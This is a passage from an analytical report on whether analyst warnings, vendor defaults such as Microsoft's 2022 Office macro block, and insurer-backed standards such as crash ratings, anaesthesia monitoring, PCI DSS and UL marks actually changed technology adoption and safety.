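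Apple had now added much of what Gartner had asked for, but this doesn't show that Gartner had changed the product. Remote erasure and password rules were ordinary features of the business phones that IT departments already managed. Any large company thinking of buying iPhones would have asked for them, and Apple had an obvious commercial reason to listen. Gartner's remark that it had noted the omissions early shows only that the criticism came first. Better evidence of its influence would be a record of Apple's own discussions, or a feature that Apple added because analysts wanted it and that customers had not asked for.

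There is no comparable count of iPhones in companies from before and after the advice. IT World Canada reported that Apple sold a million phones in a little over two months, when they were available only in the United States and on one network. Those sales show strong demand from individuals, which was never in doubt. Dulaney expected that demand to renew companies' interest in the iPhone, so Gartner was again forecasting the success of a product it had told clients not to support.

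If many IT departments refused to connect iPhones until Apple released new software in July 2008, they delayed adoption by about a year. Some of that delay would have happened without Gartner's warning, because the iPhone worked poorly with company email and so was not much use for work. Still, the warning more plausibly affected when companies adopted the iPhone than whether they eventually did. It may also have affected how they used it, since companies that waited could require passwords and erase phones remotely from the start.

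Over the next few years companies increasingly had to deal with phones that employees owned. Apple added support for mobile device management in 2010, which let IT departments set rules on many phones from one place. In 2013 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose security guidance is widely used, revised its advice on mobile devices to focus on such central management and to cover personal phones. The use of employees' own phones was already widespread by then, so NIST was helping companies control a practice it could hardly have stopped.

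### Cloud computing

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage or software over the internet instead of running it on one's own machines. In June 2008 Jay Heiser and Mark Nicolett of Gartner published *Assessing the Security Risks of Cloud Computing*. The note has nine headings under what to evaluate, but many people came to know it as a list of seven risks, partly through a press report that gave that number.

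Heiser and Nicolett worried that customers could not see how a cloud provider worked. A customer might not know which country its data was in, who could read it, or whether the provider had passed some of the work to another company. They advised companies to decide which uses were too risky and to add any safeguards needed before going fully live. They also advised companies to refuse to deal with any provider that would not give details of its security, and to have a neutral outsider assess a provider's security where possible. They thought that in some situations companies should not accept cloud computing without more assurance than providers then offered.

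This was a warning about how to adopt the cloud. Datamation's reporter read it that way, writing that the two analysts did not oppose companies using cloud services but wanted them to understand the risks first. Later that month, Gartner (2008) announced that cloud computing would be as influential as e-business. Both managers who wanted to move to the cloud and security chiefs who wanted to slow the move could therefore quote Gartner from June 2008.

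The warning was also useful to some vendors. IBM, which sold services as well as computers for companies' own data centres, reprinted the whole note in one of its publications. In the note, Heiser and Nicolett wrote that a company's own IT department would always be more transparent than an outside provider, a claim that could help IBM sell those computers.

By 2010 Gartner was trying to make the cloud easier to accept. It published seven rights and responsibilities for cloud customers and providers, and urged companies to insist on them in negotiations. Gartner analyst Daryl Plummer said that securing these rights would "encourage enterprises to put more of their business into the cloud" (Gartner, 2010). By the mid-2010s Gartner's concern had shifted from whether providers were safe to how safely customers used them, and it forecast that customers would be at fault in nearly all cloud security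 failures.

Good adoption figures begin too late to show whether growth in cloud computing slowed after the 2008 note. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 19% of EU companies with at least ten employees paid for cloud services in 2014 and about 45% did in 2023, but no comparable figure exists for 2007. Early market estimates measured spending, and many were forecasts. In 2009, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, quoted a forecast from IDC, another analyst firm, that worldwide spending would rise from $17.4 billion that year to $44.2 billion in 2013. Such forecasts may have encouraged companies to move to the cloud.

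Providers became more open, and independent certificates became common, as Heiser and Nicolett had predicted. Their note described an early example, a public website where the software company Salesforce showed when its service had and had not been working. Salesforce set up the site before Gartner recommended transparency, so at least some providers had decided for themselves that openness would help them sell.

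Heiser and Nicolett also knew that many decisions about the cloud bypassed the people who read their notes. They warned that business managers were using outside computing services without permission, and recommended a recognised approval process so that managers would know what was allowed. Unapproved use grew anyway. Cisco reported in 2015 that IT departments thought their companies used 51 cloud services on average, but that they actually used 730. Cisco sold a service for detecting unapproved use, so it gained from reporting a large gap, and it counted a trivial website the same as a customer database. Even if the true number were a tenth as large, IT departments would have been unaware of many of the services their companies used.

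Companies' official decisions may not show how much effect a warning had, because employees could adopt some technologies without approval. An employee with a credit card could start using a cloud service in minutes, whereas moving a company's website to a different server took planning. The easier it was to start using a technology, the less effect a warning to the IT department could have. In some companies, a warning may even have reduced security, if staff who expected a refusal didn't ask for approval and so received no help with safeguards.

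### What a good rating is worth to a vendor

Analysts also rank competing products, and the effects of those rankings should be easier to study than the effects of warnings because purchases follow soon afterwards. However, the available figures are weak evidence, and most come from companies with a commercial interest.

CCgroup, a public relations firm that helps vendors deal with analysts, asked technology buyers what influenced which technologies they adopted. Analysts were named by 67%, industry events by 68% and the business technology press by 68%. CCgroup found that analysts mattered more once buyers were choosing between suppliers. If buyers reported their habits accurately, analysts influence which product a company buys more than whether it buys that kind of product.

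Real Story Group's *Industry analyst research is invaluable in social-collaboration software selection* goes further and credits analysts with better purchases. Real Story Group, itself an analyst firm, found that buyers who had used analyst research were more satisfied with their software, and the difference was too large to be due to chance. But a company that pays for research before buying probably also has a bigger budget and plans its projects more carefully, and either could explain the higher satisfaction.

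ZL Technologies, the email archiving company that sued Gartner over its "Niche Player" ranking, made much larger claims about sales, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc* (2009). ZL said it had lost business with a services company of more than 140,000 employees, a medical university and a large electronics supplier, among others. It also said the US Department of Veterans Affairs had made a $16 million purchase from Dell based entirely on the Magic Quadrant. Oracle, which tried to resell ZL's products, allegedly complained of getting "Gartnered" when customers refused to look at them. ZL believed its worst losses came from buyers it never met, because they had ruled it out after seeing the ranking.

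Press reports disagree about how much ZL sought in damages. American Banker's *Attacking the Magic* gives $396 million plus $1.3 billion in punitive damages, while Daily Research News Online's *Judge Rules for Gartner in Damages Case* (2009) gives $132 million. Because $396 million is exactly three times $132 million, the reports may describe the same claim before and after a legal rule tripled the damages. ZL, a private company with limited outside funding, thought the ranking important enough to sue the world's largest analyst firm.

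The case doesn't show whether ZL was right about its losses. It ended at the stage where a judge decides whether to dismiss a case and assumes that the factual claims are true, so ZL never had to prove that a customer had turned it down because of Gartner. NetScout, another vendor unhappy with its place in a Magic Quadrant, lost a similar case in the Connecticut Supreme Court in 2020, as Gartner notes on its website.

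ZL's complaint also contains a reason to doubt its figures. In 2008 Gartner had cautioned that ZL concentrated on engineering and needed to become more visible and expand its sales channels. If Gartner was right, ZL would have lost many of those customers anyway, because weak marketing would have hurt both its sales and its ranking. To separate the effect of the ranking from that of weak marketing, a researcher could compare vendors just inside the "Leader" quadrant with those just outside it. These vendors should be similar in most other ways, so a sharp difference in their later sales would suggest that the label itself mattered.

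### Lessons from a few famous warnings

People remember the warnings about IIS, the iPhone and the cloud partly because the technologies succeeded. If Apple had given up on the iPhone in 2008, few would now recall that Gartner advised against it. Warnings that companies followed are easy to forget because the product disappears and nobody has a reason to write about it. A collection of famous warnings therefore tends to make analysts look less influential than they are.

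The cases still show that a warning from Gartner cannot keep companies away from a technology that their staff and customers want, but they don't rule out smaller effects. Gartner could have delayed adoption of the iPhone by several months in thousands of companies, and the delay would not be visible in any figures from the time.

In all three cases Gartner also said what would make the product acceptable, and vendors later supplied some of it. Gartner then became more favourable or companies kept buying. We would expect this if analysts influence vendors more than they influence buyers, but also if analysts repeat what buyers tell them, since vendors would hear the same complaints from their own customers. The two explanations are hard to separate because Gartner's analysts take a great many calls from buyers.

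A larger study could provide better evidence by taking every product that Gartner told clients to avoid or postpone over ten years or so, including the forgotten ones, and pairing each with a similar product that Gartner did not warn about. Even then, Gartner does not choose its targets at random. It warned about IIS because worms had just infected a great many IIS servers, and the worms would have put off some buyers even without a warning. Comparing Gartner's subscribers with similar non-subscribers would partly solve this, because both groups would know about the worms. But the press reported all three warnings, so non-subscribers could read about them too.

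## Office macros: advice to block them and a change of default

Advice about Office macros was narrower than Gartner's warnings about IIS or the iPhone. Companies could follow it by changing a setting, without giving up Word or Excel, but for years many did not. In 2022 Microsoft changed the default setting, which allows a comparison between years of advice and a new default.

### A program inside a document

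A macro is a small program inside an Office document. Most macros are written in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), a programming language that comes with Office, though Excel can also run an older type called XL4. Companies use macros for repetitive work, such as collecting figures from a dozen spreadsheets into a monthly report. Some companies also sell documents that contain macros. In a comment under Microsoft's 2022 announcement of the new default, one customer complained that their entire business was creating Excel reports for clients, and that they now heard from those clients about the problem every day.

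Criminals can write macros too. An attack might begin with an email whose attachment looks like an invoice. When the recipient opens it, Office shows a warning and does not run the macro. But according to Sophos' *That didn't last!*, the criminal has usually added instructions on which button to press, often with an arrow and a believable excuse. One click then runs the macro with the recipient's access to documents and the company network, and the macro can install other malicious software.

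### From warnings to a setting

Macro attacks date from the 1990s. Sophos' *Office macro security* criticizes Microsoft for then taking 20 to 25 years to block macros from the internet by default. Microsoft relied on warnings for much of that time. Office 2010 added Protected View, which opens a risky document with its macros switched off until the user leaves that view, and criminals began telling people to leave it.

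In March 2016 Microsoft gave administrators a setting that blocked macros in files from the internet and removed the button for enabling them. Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* (2016) explained that criminals had become better at persuading people to click through the warnings. It also reported that 98% of the threats aimed at Office used macros, though this counted attacks Microsoft had detected, not infections. The setting was off by default, and Sophos thought turning it on was difficult for small businesses. Microsoft later recommended the setting in its security baseline, a list of suggested settings for companies.

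Governments gave similar advice. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, publishes a list of basic security controls called the Essential Eight. *Essential Eight Maturity Model November 2023 Update*, by the IT services company AC3, dates the list to February 2017. Under the Directorate's *Restrict Microsoft Office macros*, organisations have to switch off macros for staff who do not need them, block macros in files from the internet and scan macros for viruses. Although the Directorate is not a private gatekeeper, a company outside government could ignore its list as easily as a Gartner report.

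Insurers may have added some pressure, but the evidence is weak. *Essential Eight Checklist 2025*, by the Australian technology company Codehyper, says that cyber insurers increasingly ask applicants for proof that they have reached Maturity Level 2, the second-highest of the scheme's four levels. That proof would cover macros as well as the scheme's other controls. But the checklist names no insurer, and it appeared about three years after Microsoft changed the default, so it does not show that insurers' questions had led companies to block macros before the change.

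### How far Australian government bodies complied

The best data on compliance come from Australian government departments and agencies, which the Directorate surveys every year, rating each control from Maturity Level 0 to 3. Until July 2022, government policy required only four of the eight controls and strongly recommended the others, including the restrictions on macros.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2022) reports that 31% of the bodies surveyed reached Level 2 on macros in the year to June 2021, and 44% a year later. Those figures count compensating controls, which are other safeguards that make up for a missing one. Without them, the figures were 23% and 35%. So in 2021, four years after the Directorate had called the control essential, fewer than a third of these bodies had it in place at the level the government later required. The share that blocked macros from the internet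 was probably higher, because Level 1 also requires that block and some bodies would have failed Level 2 for other reasons.

Making a control compulsory did not guarantee compliance either. The Australian Signals Directorate's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2020* (2021) reported that 66% of the bodies bound by the policy rated their own work on the four compulsory controls as "ad hoc" or "developing", meaning that the work was partial or not fully effective. The Directorate found that some bodies misunderstood the Essential Eight and that many lacked money and skilled staff. HR Career's *Cyber immaturity revealed* quoted the national auditor as saying that it had found no significant improvement over time in its earlier audits.

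From July 2022 the government required Level 2 on all eight controls. Microsoft changed its default the same year, so either change could have improved the macro figures. The other seven controls provide a rough comparison, because the new macro default could not have affected them. The figures in the table come from the Australian Signals Directorate's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2023* (2023) and include credit for compensating controls.

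| Control | Compulsory before July 2022? | Level 2 in 2021–22 | Level 2 in 2022–23 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office macro settings | No | 44% | 64% | +20 |
| Regular backups | No | 55% | 71% | +16 |
| Removing or restricting risky software features | No | 34% | 48% | +14 |
| MFA | No | 44% | 53% | +9 |
| Allowing only approved programs | Yes | 52% | 57% | +5 |
| Restricting administrator accounts | Yes | 35% | 40% | +5 |
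| Patching applications | Yes | 42% | 44% | +2 |
| Patching operating systems | Yes | 47% | 46% | −1 |

Macros improved most, but the other three newly compulsory controls also rose by 13 points on average, compared with about 3 points for the four that were already compulsory. The government's rule therefore looks like a bigger cause than Microsoft's default, which may explain some of the remaining 7 points of the macro increase. This estimate is rough because macro settings may be easier to change than backups, and the Directorate tightened its patching requirements that year, which would have held down two of the figures. The rule also applied to only about half of the government's bodies, but the survey included the rest.

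*The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025) reports that 81% of bodies reached Level 2 on macros in the year to June 2025, the highest figure for any of the eight controls. Only 22% reached it on all eight. The macro figure had been 68% a year earlier, but most of the other controls improved by similar amounts, so the rise probably had little to do with macros in particular. The requirements had also changed. In November 2023 the Australian Signals Directorate (2023) stopped requiring bodies to record when macros ran, partly because Windows did not support this well, and made several other controls harder to satisfy.

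All these figures depend on what public bodies reported about themselves. Private companies, which had no government deadline to meet, may have done less.

### The new default

On 7 February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block VBA macros from the internet by default. It had announced a similar change for XL4 macros in October 2021. Check Point Research's *The Death of "Please Enable Macros" and What it Means* (2022) points out that Office had technically blocked VBA macros before, but users could enable them with a single click. The message shown under the new default had no button for enabling them. To run the macro, a user had to save the file and remove the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to files from the internet. The change covered only the Windows versions of five Office programs.

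Some users received the new default in April. On 8 July Microsoft said it had temporarily withdrawn the change "following user feedback", according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Reverses Office Macro Blocking Decision* (2022). Microsoft resumed the rollout on 20 July, after rewriting its instructions for users and administrators. Companies on its twice-yearly update schedule were not due to get the new default until 10 January 2023.

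Criminals cut their use of macros before then. *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, a report by the email security company Proofpoint, found that the use of macros in the malicious email campaigns the company tracks fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly reports that the number of campaigns using VBA macros fell from just under 70 in October to just over 21 in June.

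Over the same period, the number of campaigns using container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. A container is a file that holds other files, such as a ZIP archive or a disk image. Windows adds the Mark of the Web to a container from the internet, but the document inside might not have the mark, in which case Office would not apply the new block to it. A container can also carry a malicious program that needs no macro. At least ten of the criminal groups that Proofpoint tracked had started using shortcut files since February 2022.

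Most of the fall in macro campaigns happened before the new default could have stopped many attacks. The default had reached only some users by June, so criminals seem to have reacted mainly to the announcements. It is hard to tell how much they would have changed their methods anyway, because there was no comparable group of criminals unaffected by the announcements. A single gang can also affect the totals. The use of XL4 macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware sent more campaigns than usual.

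Proofpoint counted campaigns, not infected computers, so its macro count would have fallen even if a gang had switched from macros to shortcut files and infected as many companies as before. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* later reported that, largely because of the new default, criminals no longer had predictable methods and were trying one technique after another. This experimentation would have taken time and money, and some of the new methods were probably less effective, but it does not prove that the criminals had fewer victims.

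Microsoft said the new default would not affect organisations that had already turned on its 2016 setting, so those organisations could serve as a comparison group. If the default prevented infections, then infections that began with an Office file should have fallen more in organisations that had left the setting off. An insurer that had asked its customers about macros and kept good claims records could have checked this.

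### Whether advice prepared the way

Criminals' continued use of macros suggests that many companies were still exposed after six years of advice. IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) cites two security companies' figures from early that year. Netskope said that 31% of the malicious downloads it blocked were Office files. Expel found that 82% of the attacks it caught before they became ransomware had begun with a Word document containing macros or a zipped JavaScript file. Expel's figure combines two methods, and both companies sell protection against such attacks. Still, criminals would be unlikely to have kept sending macros if nearly every company had blocked them, and they moved away from macros within months of Microsoft's announcements.

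This is roughly what one would expect, because advice protects a company only if someone there reads it, has the authority to change the setting and is willing to deal with the complaints. A new default protects companies that do none of this, including small ones with no security staff, and leaves the extra work to the people who want to run a macro from the internet. The new default also led one supplier to add a safeguard without being required to. In a comment under Microsoft's announcement, the company, which sold a financial model, said it had bought a certificate for signing its macros so that its clients' IT teams would trust them.

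But the earlier advice may have made the default easier to introduce. In the announcement, the Microsoft engineering director Hani Saliba wrote that the company had for years recommended blocking macros from the internet and that "many customers have done so". Those customers had shown that organisations could work this way, and they had little reason to complain about a default that changed nothing for them. If nobody had followed the advice, the new default would have disrupted more customers, and Microsoft might have waited longer to introduce it.

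There is less evidence that customers pressed Microsoft to act. In its announcement, Microsoft attributed the change to ransomware, remote work, the move to the cloud and criminals' continued success in persuading people to enable macros. It did not credit analysts, insurers or government guidance. TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default* said it was unclear why Microsoft acted when it did, and the company declined to comment. This does not rule out pressure, since companies do not always admit to giving in to it.

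In July 2022, pressure on Microsoft from both sides became public. The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* reported that Microsoft paused the change after complaints from some clients and then faced a backlash from security experts. The backlash may have hastened the change's return, although Microsoft had said from the start that the pause was temporary. The evidence that the default changed criminals' behavior is stronger than the evidence that outside advice changed Microsoft's.

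An insurer or analyst firm that wants companies to use a safer setting might therefore achieve more by persuading one vendor than by advising thousands of customers. However, the vendor has to be willing to interrupt some customers' work. In 2025 Microsoft planned another new default, which would have stopped Excel workbooks from updating links to certain risky file types. It put the plan on hold in November, the month the change was due to start, according to *External workbook links to blocked file types will be disabled by default* (Microsoft, 2025).

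## Private standards and certificates: cloud services, payment cards and safety programmes backed by insurers

A certificate gives a safety recommendation some force, because customers, insurers or officials can refuse to deal with a company that doesn't have one. The amount of force depends on what the company loses if they refuse. A cloud provider without the right certificate may lose a sale, whereas an American nuclear plant without insurance cannot legally keep running.

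Insurers founded or paid for several of the best-known successful programmes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) presents four of them, for electrical goods, cars, anaesthesia and nuclear power, as models for insuring AI agents. Trout and several co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and others work for insurers and brokers, so they have an interest in showing that insurers make technology safer. The original sources for some of their figures support a weaker claim than the paper's.

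### Cloud certificates and lost sales

In 2008 Heiser and Nicolett of Gartner advised companies to have a neutral outsider assess a cloud provider's security. Few customers could afford to pay for an assessment alone, and no large provider would have let thousands of inspectors into its data centres. Auditors' reports and certificates let one inspection serve many customers.

Purchasing departments commonly ask providers for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion of a provider's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. The report has no pass mark, so a customer has to read it to find out which controls failed. ISO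 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and companies that meet it receive a certificate. The provider chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a customer needs to check that the service it is buying is included.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, opened a public register of providers in 2011. Providers can publish their own answers to a standard list of security questions, or pay an outside auditor for a higher level of assurance. The US government set up FedRAMP in the same year so that a cloud service goes through one security assessment, which any federal agency can reuse. FedRAMP is a public rule and carries a stronger penalty than the private schemes, since a provider without authorisation loses access to most federal business.

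FedRAMP probably slowed some agencies' move to the cloud, because an assessment can take many months and cost the provider hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Private certificates had less opportunity to slow adoption, because a young provider often gets its first SOC 2 report when a large customer that already wants the service asks for one. The report then makes the purchase easier, because the customer's security team can read it instead of writing its own questionnaire. Certificates therefore seem more likely to have sped up purchases than prevented them. The share of EU companies paying for cloud services more than doubled between 2014 and 2023, but that demand may have led providers to get certificates, rather than the other way around.

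Evidence that these certificates reduce breaches is scarce. One of the few comparisons looks at insurance claims by companies with and without Cyber Essentials, a certificate that the British government backs. A fair comparison of cloud providers would be difficult because those that take security seriously are more likely to get certified, but the largest certified providers are the most attractive targets. Many cloud breaches also start with a customer's mistake, such as leaving a database open to the public, and the provider's certificate does not cover such mistakes.

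An accounting firm that a cloud provider pays for a SOC 2 report has no financial stake in the risks it assesses. Trout and colleagues make the same complaint about firms that check AI systems. A lapsed ISO 27001 certificate can have some legal consequences, since a cyber insurer may dispute a claim if the company said it was certified. But American courts rarely use ISO 27001 to decide whether a company's security was reasonable. They prefer NIST's framework, which is free and comes from a government body.

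### Car crash ratings

A carmaker can still sell a car that does badly in insurers' crash tests, and the only penalty is a poor rating, which buyers may look up. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by insurers, began publishing ratings in 1995, with a test that simulated a partial head-on collision. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, about half of the cars at first earned "marginal" or "poor", the two lowest ratings. Since the 2013 model year, virtually all have earned the top rating, "good".

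Carmakers clearly learned to pass the test, but it is harder to say how many lives the test has saved. Trout and colleagues write that the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from model years 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999. They attribute much of this to design changes that the ratings prompted. Their source is a 2018 paper by Viano and Parenteau whose title mentions stronger roofs, but also "curtain and side airbags, and other safety improvements".

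Those other improvements matter a lot. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimated that curtain airbags that inflate in a rollover cut deaths by 41% in crashes that began with the car rolling over. It estimated separately that a roof able to bear an extra load equal to the car's weight cut the odds of severe injury by about 14% for people who stayed inside the car. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, also became compulsory during this period. It mainly prevents rollovers, so it should affect the risk within a rollover only by changing which kinds of rollover still happen.

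IIHS staff members Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026) estimate in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* that the ratings saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. They attribute only 1,432 of these (3%) to the roof test, compared with 24,920 to the original front test and 18,224 to the side test.

For each test, Schumacher and colleagues compared death rates in cars rated good with death rates in cars rated lower. They then estimated how many more people would have died each year if the share of good cars had never risen:

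lives saved = D × E × (G − G₀) ÷ (1 − E × G)

D is the number of deaths that year in the kind of crash the test simulates. E is the proportion by which the death rate is lower in cars rated good. G is that year's share of cars rated good, and G₀ is the share in the starting year.

Suppose there are 1,000 deaths, good cars have a 40% lower death rate, and their share has risen from 10% to 90%. The formula gives 500 lives saved, which assumes that the ratings caused the whole rise. If half of all cars would have been good by then without the ratings, the answer falls to 250.

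To try to remove the effect of other safety features, Schumacher and colleagues counted only cars with front airbags and, from the 2008 model year, only cars that also had side airbags and stability control. They also calculated the results separately for people who wore seat belts and people who didn't, because belt use was lower in the worse-rated cars. They didn't adjust for drivers' age or sex, though they found their estimates broadly similar to those of earlier studies that did. One of those studies found that drivers of cars rated good had 74% lower odds of dying in head-on crashes than drivers of those rated poor. Across all crashes the odds were 34% lower, but the margin of error included no benefit.

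NHTSA gave the ratings less credit. Schumacher and colleagues note that the agency's 2024 report on lives saved by safer cars attributed most of those lives to federal standards. Apart from the first few years of the government's own ratings, the report attributed none directly to a testing programme, because it had already counted the same improvements elsewhere.

Regulation, the rival explanation, may itself partly reflect insurers' lobbying. IIHS (2008) told a US Senate committee that sport utility vehicles with stronger roofs had lower injury risks in nearly 23,000 real rollovers, and asked for a stricter federal rule. The government published one in 2009, but it was much weaker than the IIHS requirement for a good rating. A roof that only just complied would have rated at the low end of "marginal". Trout counts lobbying for stricter rules among the ways insurers reduce losses, and some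 of the benefit of the federal rule may be due to IIHS.

The ratings probably saved thousands of lives, though perhaps far fewer than 48,000. Schumacher and colleagues also claim a nearly 900-fold return, comparing $538 billion in benefits with the $600 million that insurers gave to IIHS and its sister organisation. The comparison leaves out what carmakers spent redesigning their cars and what buyers then paid for them.

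### Anaesthetists and higher premiums

After anaesthetists' malpractice premiums rose in the United States in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists started the Closed Claims Project. Its reviewers study confidential files on finished claims for common causes of injury and recommend safer practices.

Trout and colleagues write that doctors who adopted these practices got 15–25% off their premiums, citing Turpin's *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (1990). Turpin worked for the anaesthetists' society, and most of the discounts in the article were for following the society's monitoring standards or using a pulse oximeter and a capnograph. A pulse oximeter measures the oxygen in a patient's blood, and a capnograph measures the carbon dioxide in their breath. Together they can warn the anaesthetist that a patient is not getting enough air while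 there is still time to act.

The discounts also varied more than the range suggests. A Texas insurer offered 6% in 1987 and later raised the discount to 25%. One in Georgia gave 5% for attending a seminar, and one in Colorado gave nothing. A Louisiana insurer went further and made pulse oximeters compulsory.

The most detailed example is from Massachusetts. In 1987 the state approved an agreement between its anaesthetists and a state-controlled insurer, which gave participating doctors discounts of 15% or 20%, depending on the type of policy. The insurer also moved them into lower risk classes as their claims fell. By July 1990 a participant with one common type of policy was paying about 43% less than the $24,268 the insurer charged before these cuts began.

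Over the previous 12 years, the insurer had received six to eight claims a year for injuries due to lack of oxygen. It received six in the second half of 1987, none involving a participating doctor. From January 1988 to February 1990, it received only two. At the old rate, it would have received at least 13. Chance is not a plausible explanation for such a large fall.

The agreement may not explain the whole fall in claims, however. Patients often take a year or more to bring a claim, so some of the claims missing in 1988 would have concerned operations before the agreement began, when anaesthetists may already have been improving their monitoring. Colorado's insurer, whose safety guidelines were voluntary, also reported fewer claims, which suggests that the discount was not essential.

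The causes of the change were "hotly debated" at the time, according to Pierce's *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining*. Pierce, who was president of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, gave much of the credit to standards and monitors, but also listed better training, better practitioners and better-organised departments. Changes in the law can also reduce claims without making patients safer. *Data on Medical Malpractice Claims Against Anesthesiologists*, a lawyer's post on the blog Day on Torts about a later fall in claims, attributes part of that fall to new limits on lawsuits.

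Deaths are a better measure than claims, but the figures are rough. Trout and colleagues report that anaesthesia killed about one patient in 10,000 in the 1970s but only one in 100,000 two decades later. They cite a 2009 paper by Li and colleagues, whose own data cover 1999 to 2005, so both figures must come from older studies, which may have counted deaths differently. A second post on the same lawyer's blog, Day on Torts' *Raise a Glass to Anesthesiologists*, gives a fall from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 200,000 or 300,000. It is a weak source, but it shows how much the figures vary. Both sets of figures show a large fall, probably because anaesthesia did become much safer.

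Trout and colleagues also note that death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims in the 1970s to 32% in the 1990s. That share could have fallen without any patient being safer, because it also falls when minor claims increase. For example, if severe claims had stayed at 56 while minor claims rose from 44 to 119, the severe share would have dropped to 32%.

Doctors wrote the monitoring standards, and insurers then helped to spread them. The threat of becoming uninsurable may have mattered more than any discount. APSF's *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums*, an account from a California insurer, says that anaesthetists realised they would have to help control their losses to "remain an insurable specialty". The insurer was adding the society's standards to its policies.

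Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors, asked whether primary care and other doctors could realistically do the same. They would find it harder because no device alerts a family doctor to a missed cancer, whereas many of the worst anaesthesia claims had one cause, a lack of oxygen, which a device could detect within moments.

### Payment cards and fines

The card networks enforce PCI DSS, their security standard, through a chain of contracts. Most merchants have a contract with a bank that processes their card payments, not with Visa or Mastercard directly, and the bank has a contract with the networks. When a merchant loses card data, the networks therefore fine the bank, which usually passes the fine on to the merchant. Large merchants need a report from an outside assessor every year, while small ones can usually fill in a self-assessment questionnaire instead.

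Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) gives results from checks made some months before the final yearly assessment. Nearly all the organisations had passed an earlier assessment, so the checks show how many had kept every control in place since then. Verizon sells advice on PCI DSS, so poor results help it find customers.

| Year | Organisations with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
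|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The last column shows that the average organisation had more than 95% of the required controls in place in 2023, a higher share than in 2015, when nearly half of organisations had all of them. Full compliance, which fell to 14.3%, is a very strict measure because one missing control counts as a failure.

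The samples were also small. Verizon's percentages for 2022 and 2023 match groups of 34 and 63 organisations, which would mean that only nine passed in 2023. With a sample that small, the true rate among similar organisations could be from about 7% to 25%. Verizon thinks the work of moving to a new version of the standard contributed to the drop.

The organisations did best at controls they could set up once. In 2023 about 90% met every requirement for encrypting card data sent over public networks, but only 48% met every requirement for regularly testing their security. More than a quarter lacked a complete list of the systems the standard covered. 14% of organisations passed all 12 of the standard's main requirements. Only about 1% would have done so if failures were spread randomly, so organisations that failed one requirement seem to have often failed several.

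Merchants' ability to comply also seems to differ by industry, although the contracts are much the same, and the threat of a fine doesn't provide the security staff a company needs to comply. According to eWeek, Verizon's 2018 report found that 78% of IT services companies were fully compliant, compared with 56% of retailers and 39% of hotels, restaurants and similar businesses.

It is unclear how far PCI DSS has reduced breaches. Most organisations are not fully compliant at any given time, so investigators will find that most breached companies were not fully compliant either, even if compliance makes no difference. eWeek's report also includes a more useful figure. Only 8.4% of organisations with a confirmed theft of card data had met the requirement to log and monitor access, compared with 60% of organisations in Verizon's 2023 checks.

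That is a big difference, and monitoring may well help companies catch intruders before they take anything. But the two figures are at least five years apart and probably describe different kinds of company. Verizon's yearly checks cover organisations that hired an assessor, while breach investigations can include small merchants that never did. Investigators who know a theft has happened may also look harder for faults. A better test would follow a large group of similar merchants and compare the data losses of those with and without monitoring.

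The fines seem to have made basic controls normal. It is hard for an organisation to take cards without being asked about PCI DSS, whereas it can take payments without ever having heard of SOC 2. The fines have been less successful at making companies maintain every control between assessments.

### Exclusion from the market: electrical goods and nuclear power

Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894, when electrical equipment was a new cause of fires. UL wrote safety standards, tested products and put its mark on those that passed. Insurers informally used the mark to decide whether to accept a product, and shops and wholesalers came to expect it too. A manufacturer without it could therefore lose most of its market, although no law required the mark.

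Governments later added their own penalties. Trout and colleagues describe how electrical codes began to require approval from UL or a similar body for some products. Insurers had created the National Fire Protection Association, the group that drafted the American code. Once a standard was part of a building code, a builder could not avoid it by finding a more lenient insurer.

Trout and colleagues' figures on fires concern a much later product, a circuit breaker that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and published a standard in 1996, and the US electrical code added a requirement in 1999. Government engineers estimated that these breakers could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving an electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

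The breakers can explain only part of that fall of about 27%. If they prevent half of electrical fires, they would have had to protect more than half of the homes at risk to account for all of it, but the code applies mainly to new wiring, and old wiring is more likely to start a fire. Safer appliances and the gradual replacement of old houses probably explain some of the rest. The stronger evidence for UL is that a private test became a condition of sale and then of building approval, which left manufacturers little choice but to comply.

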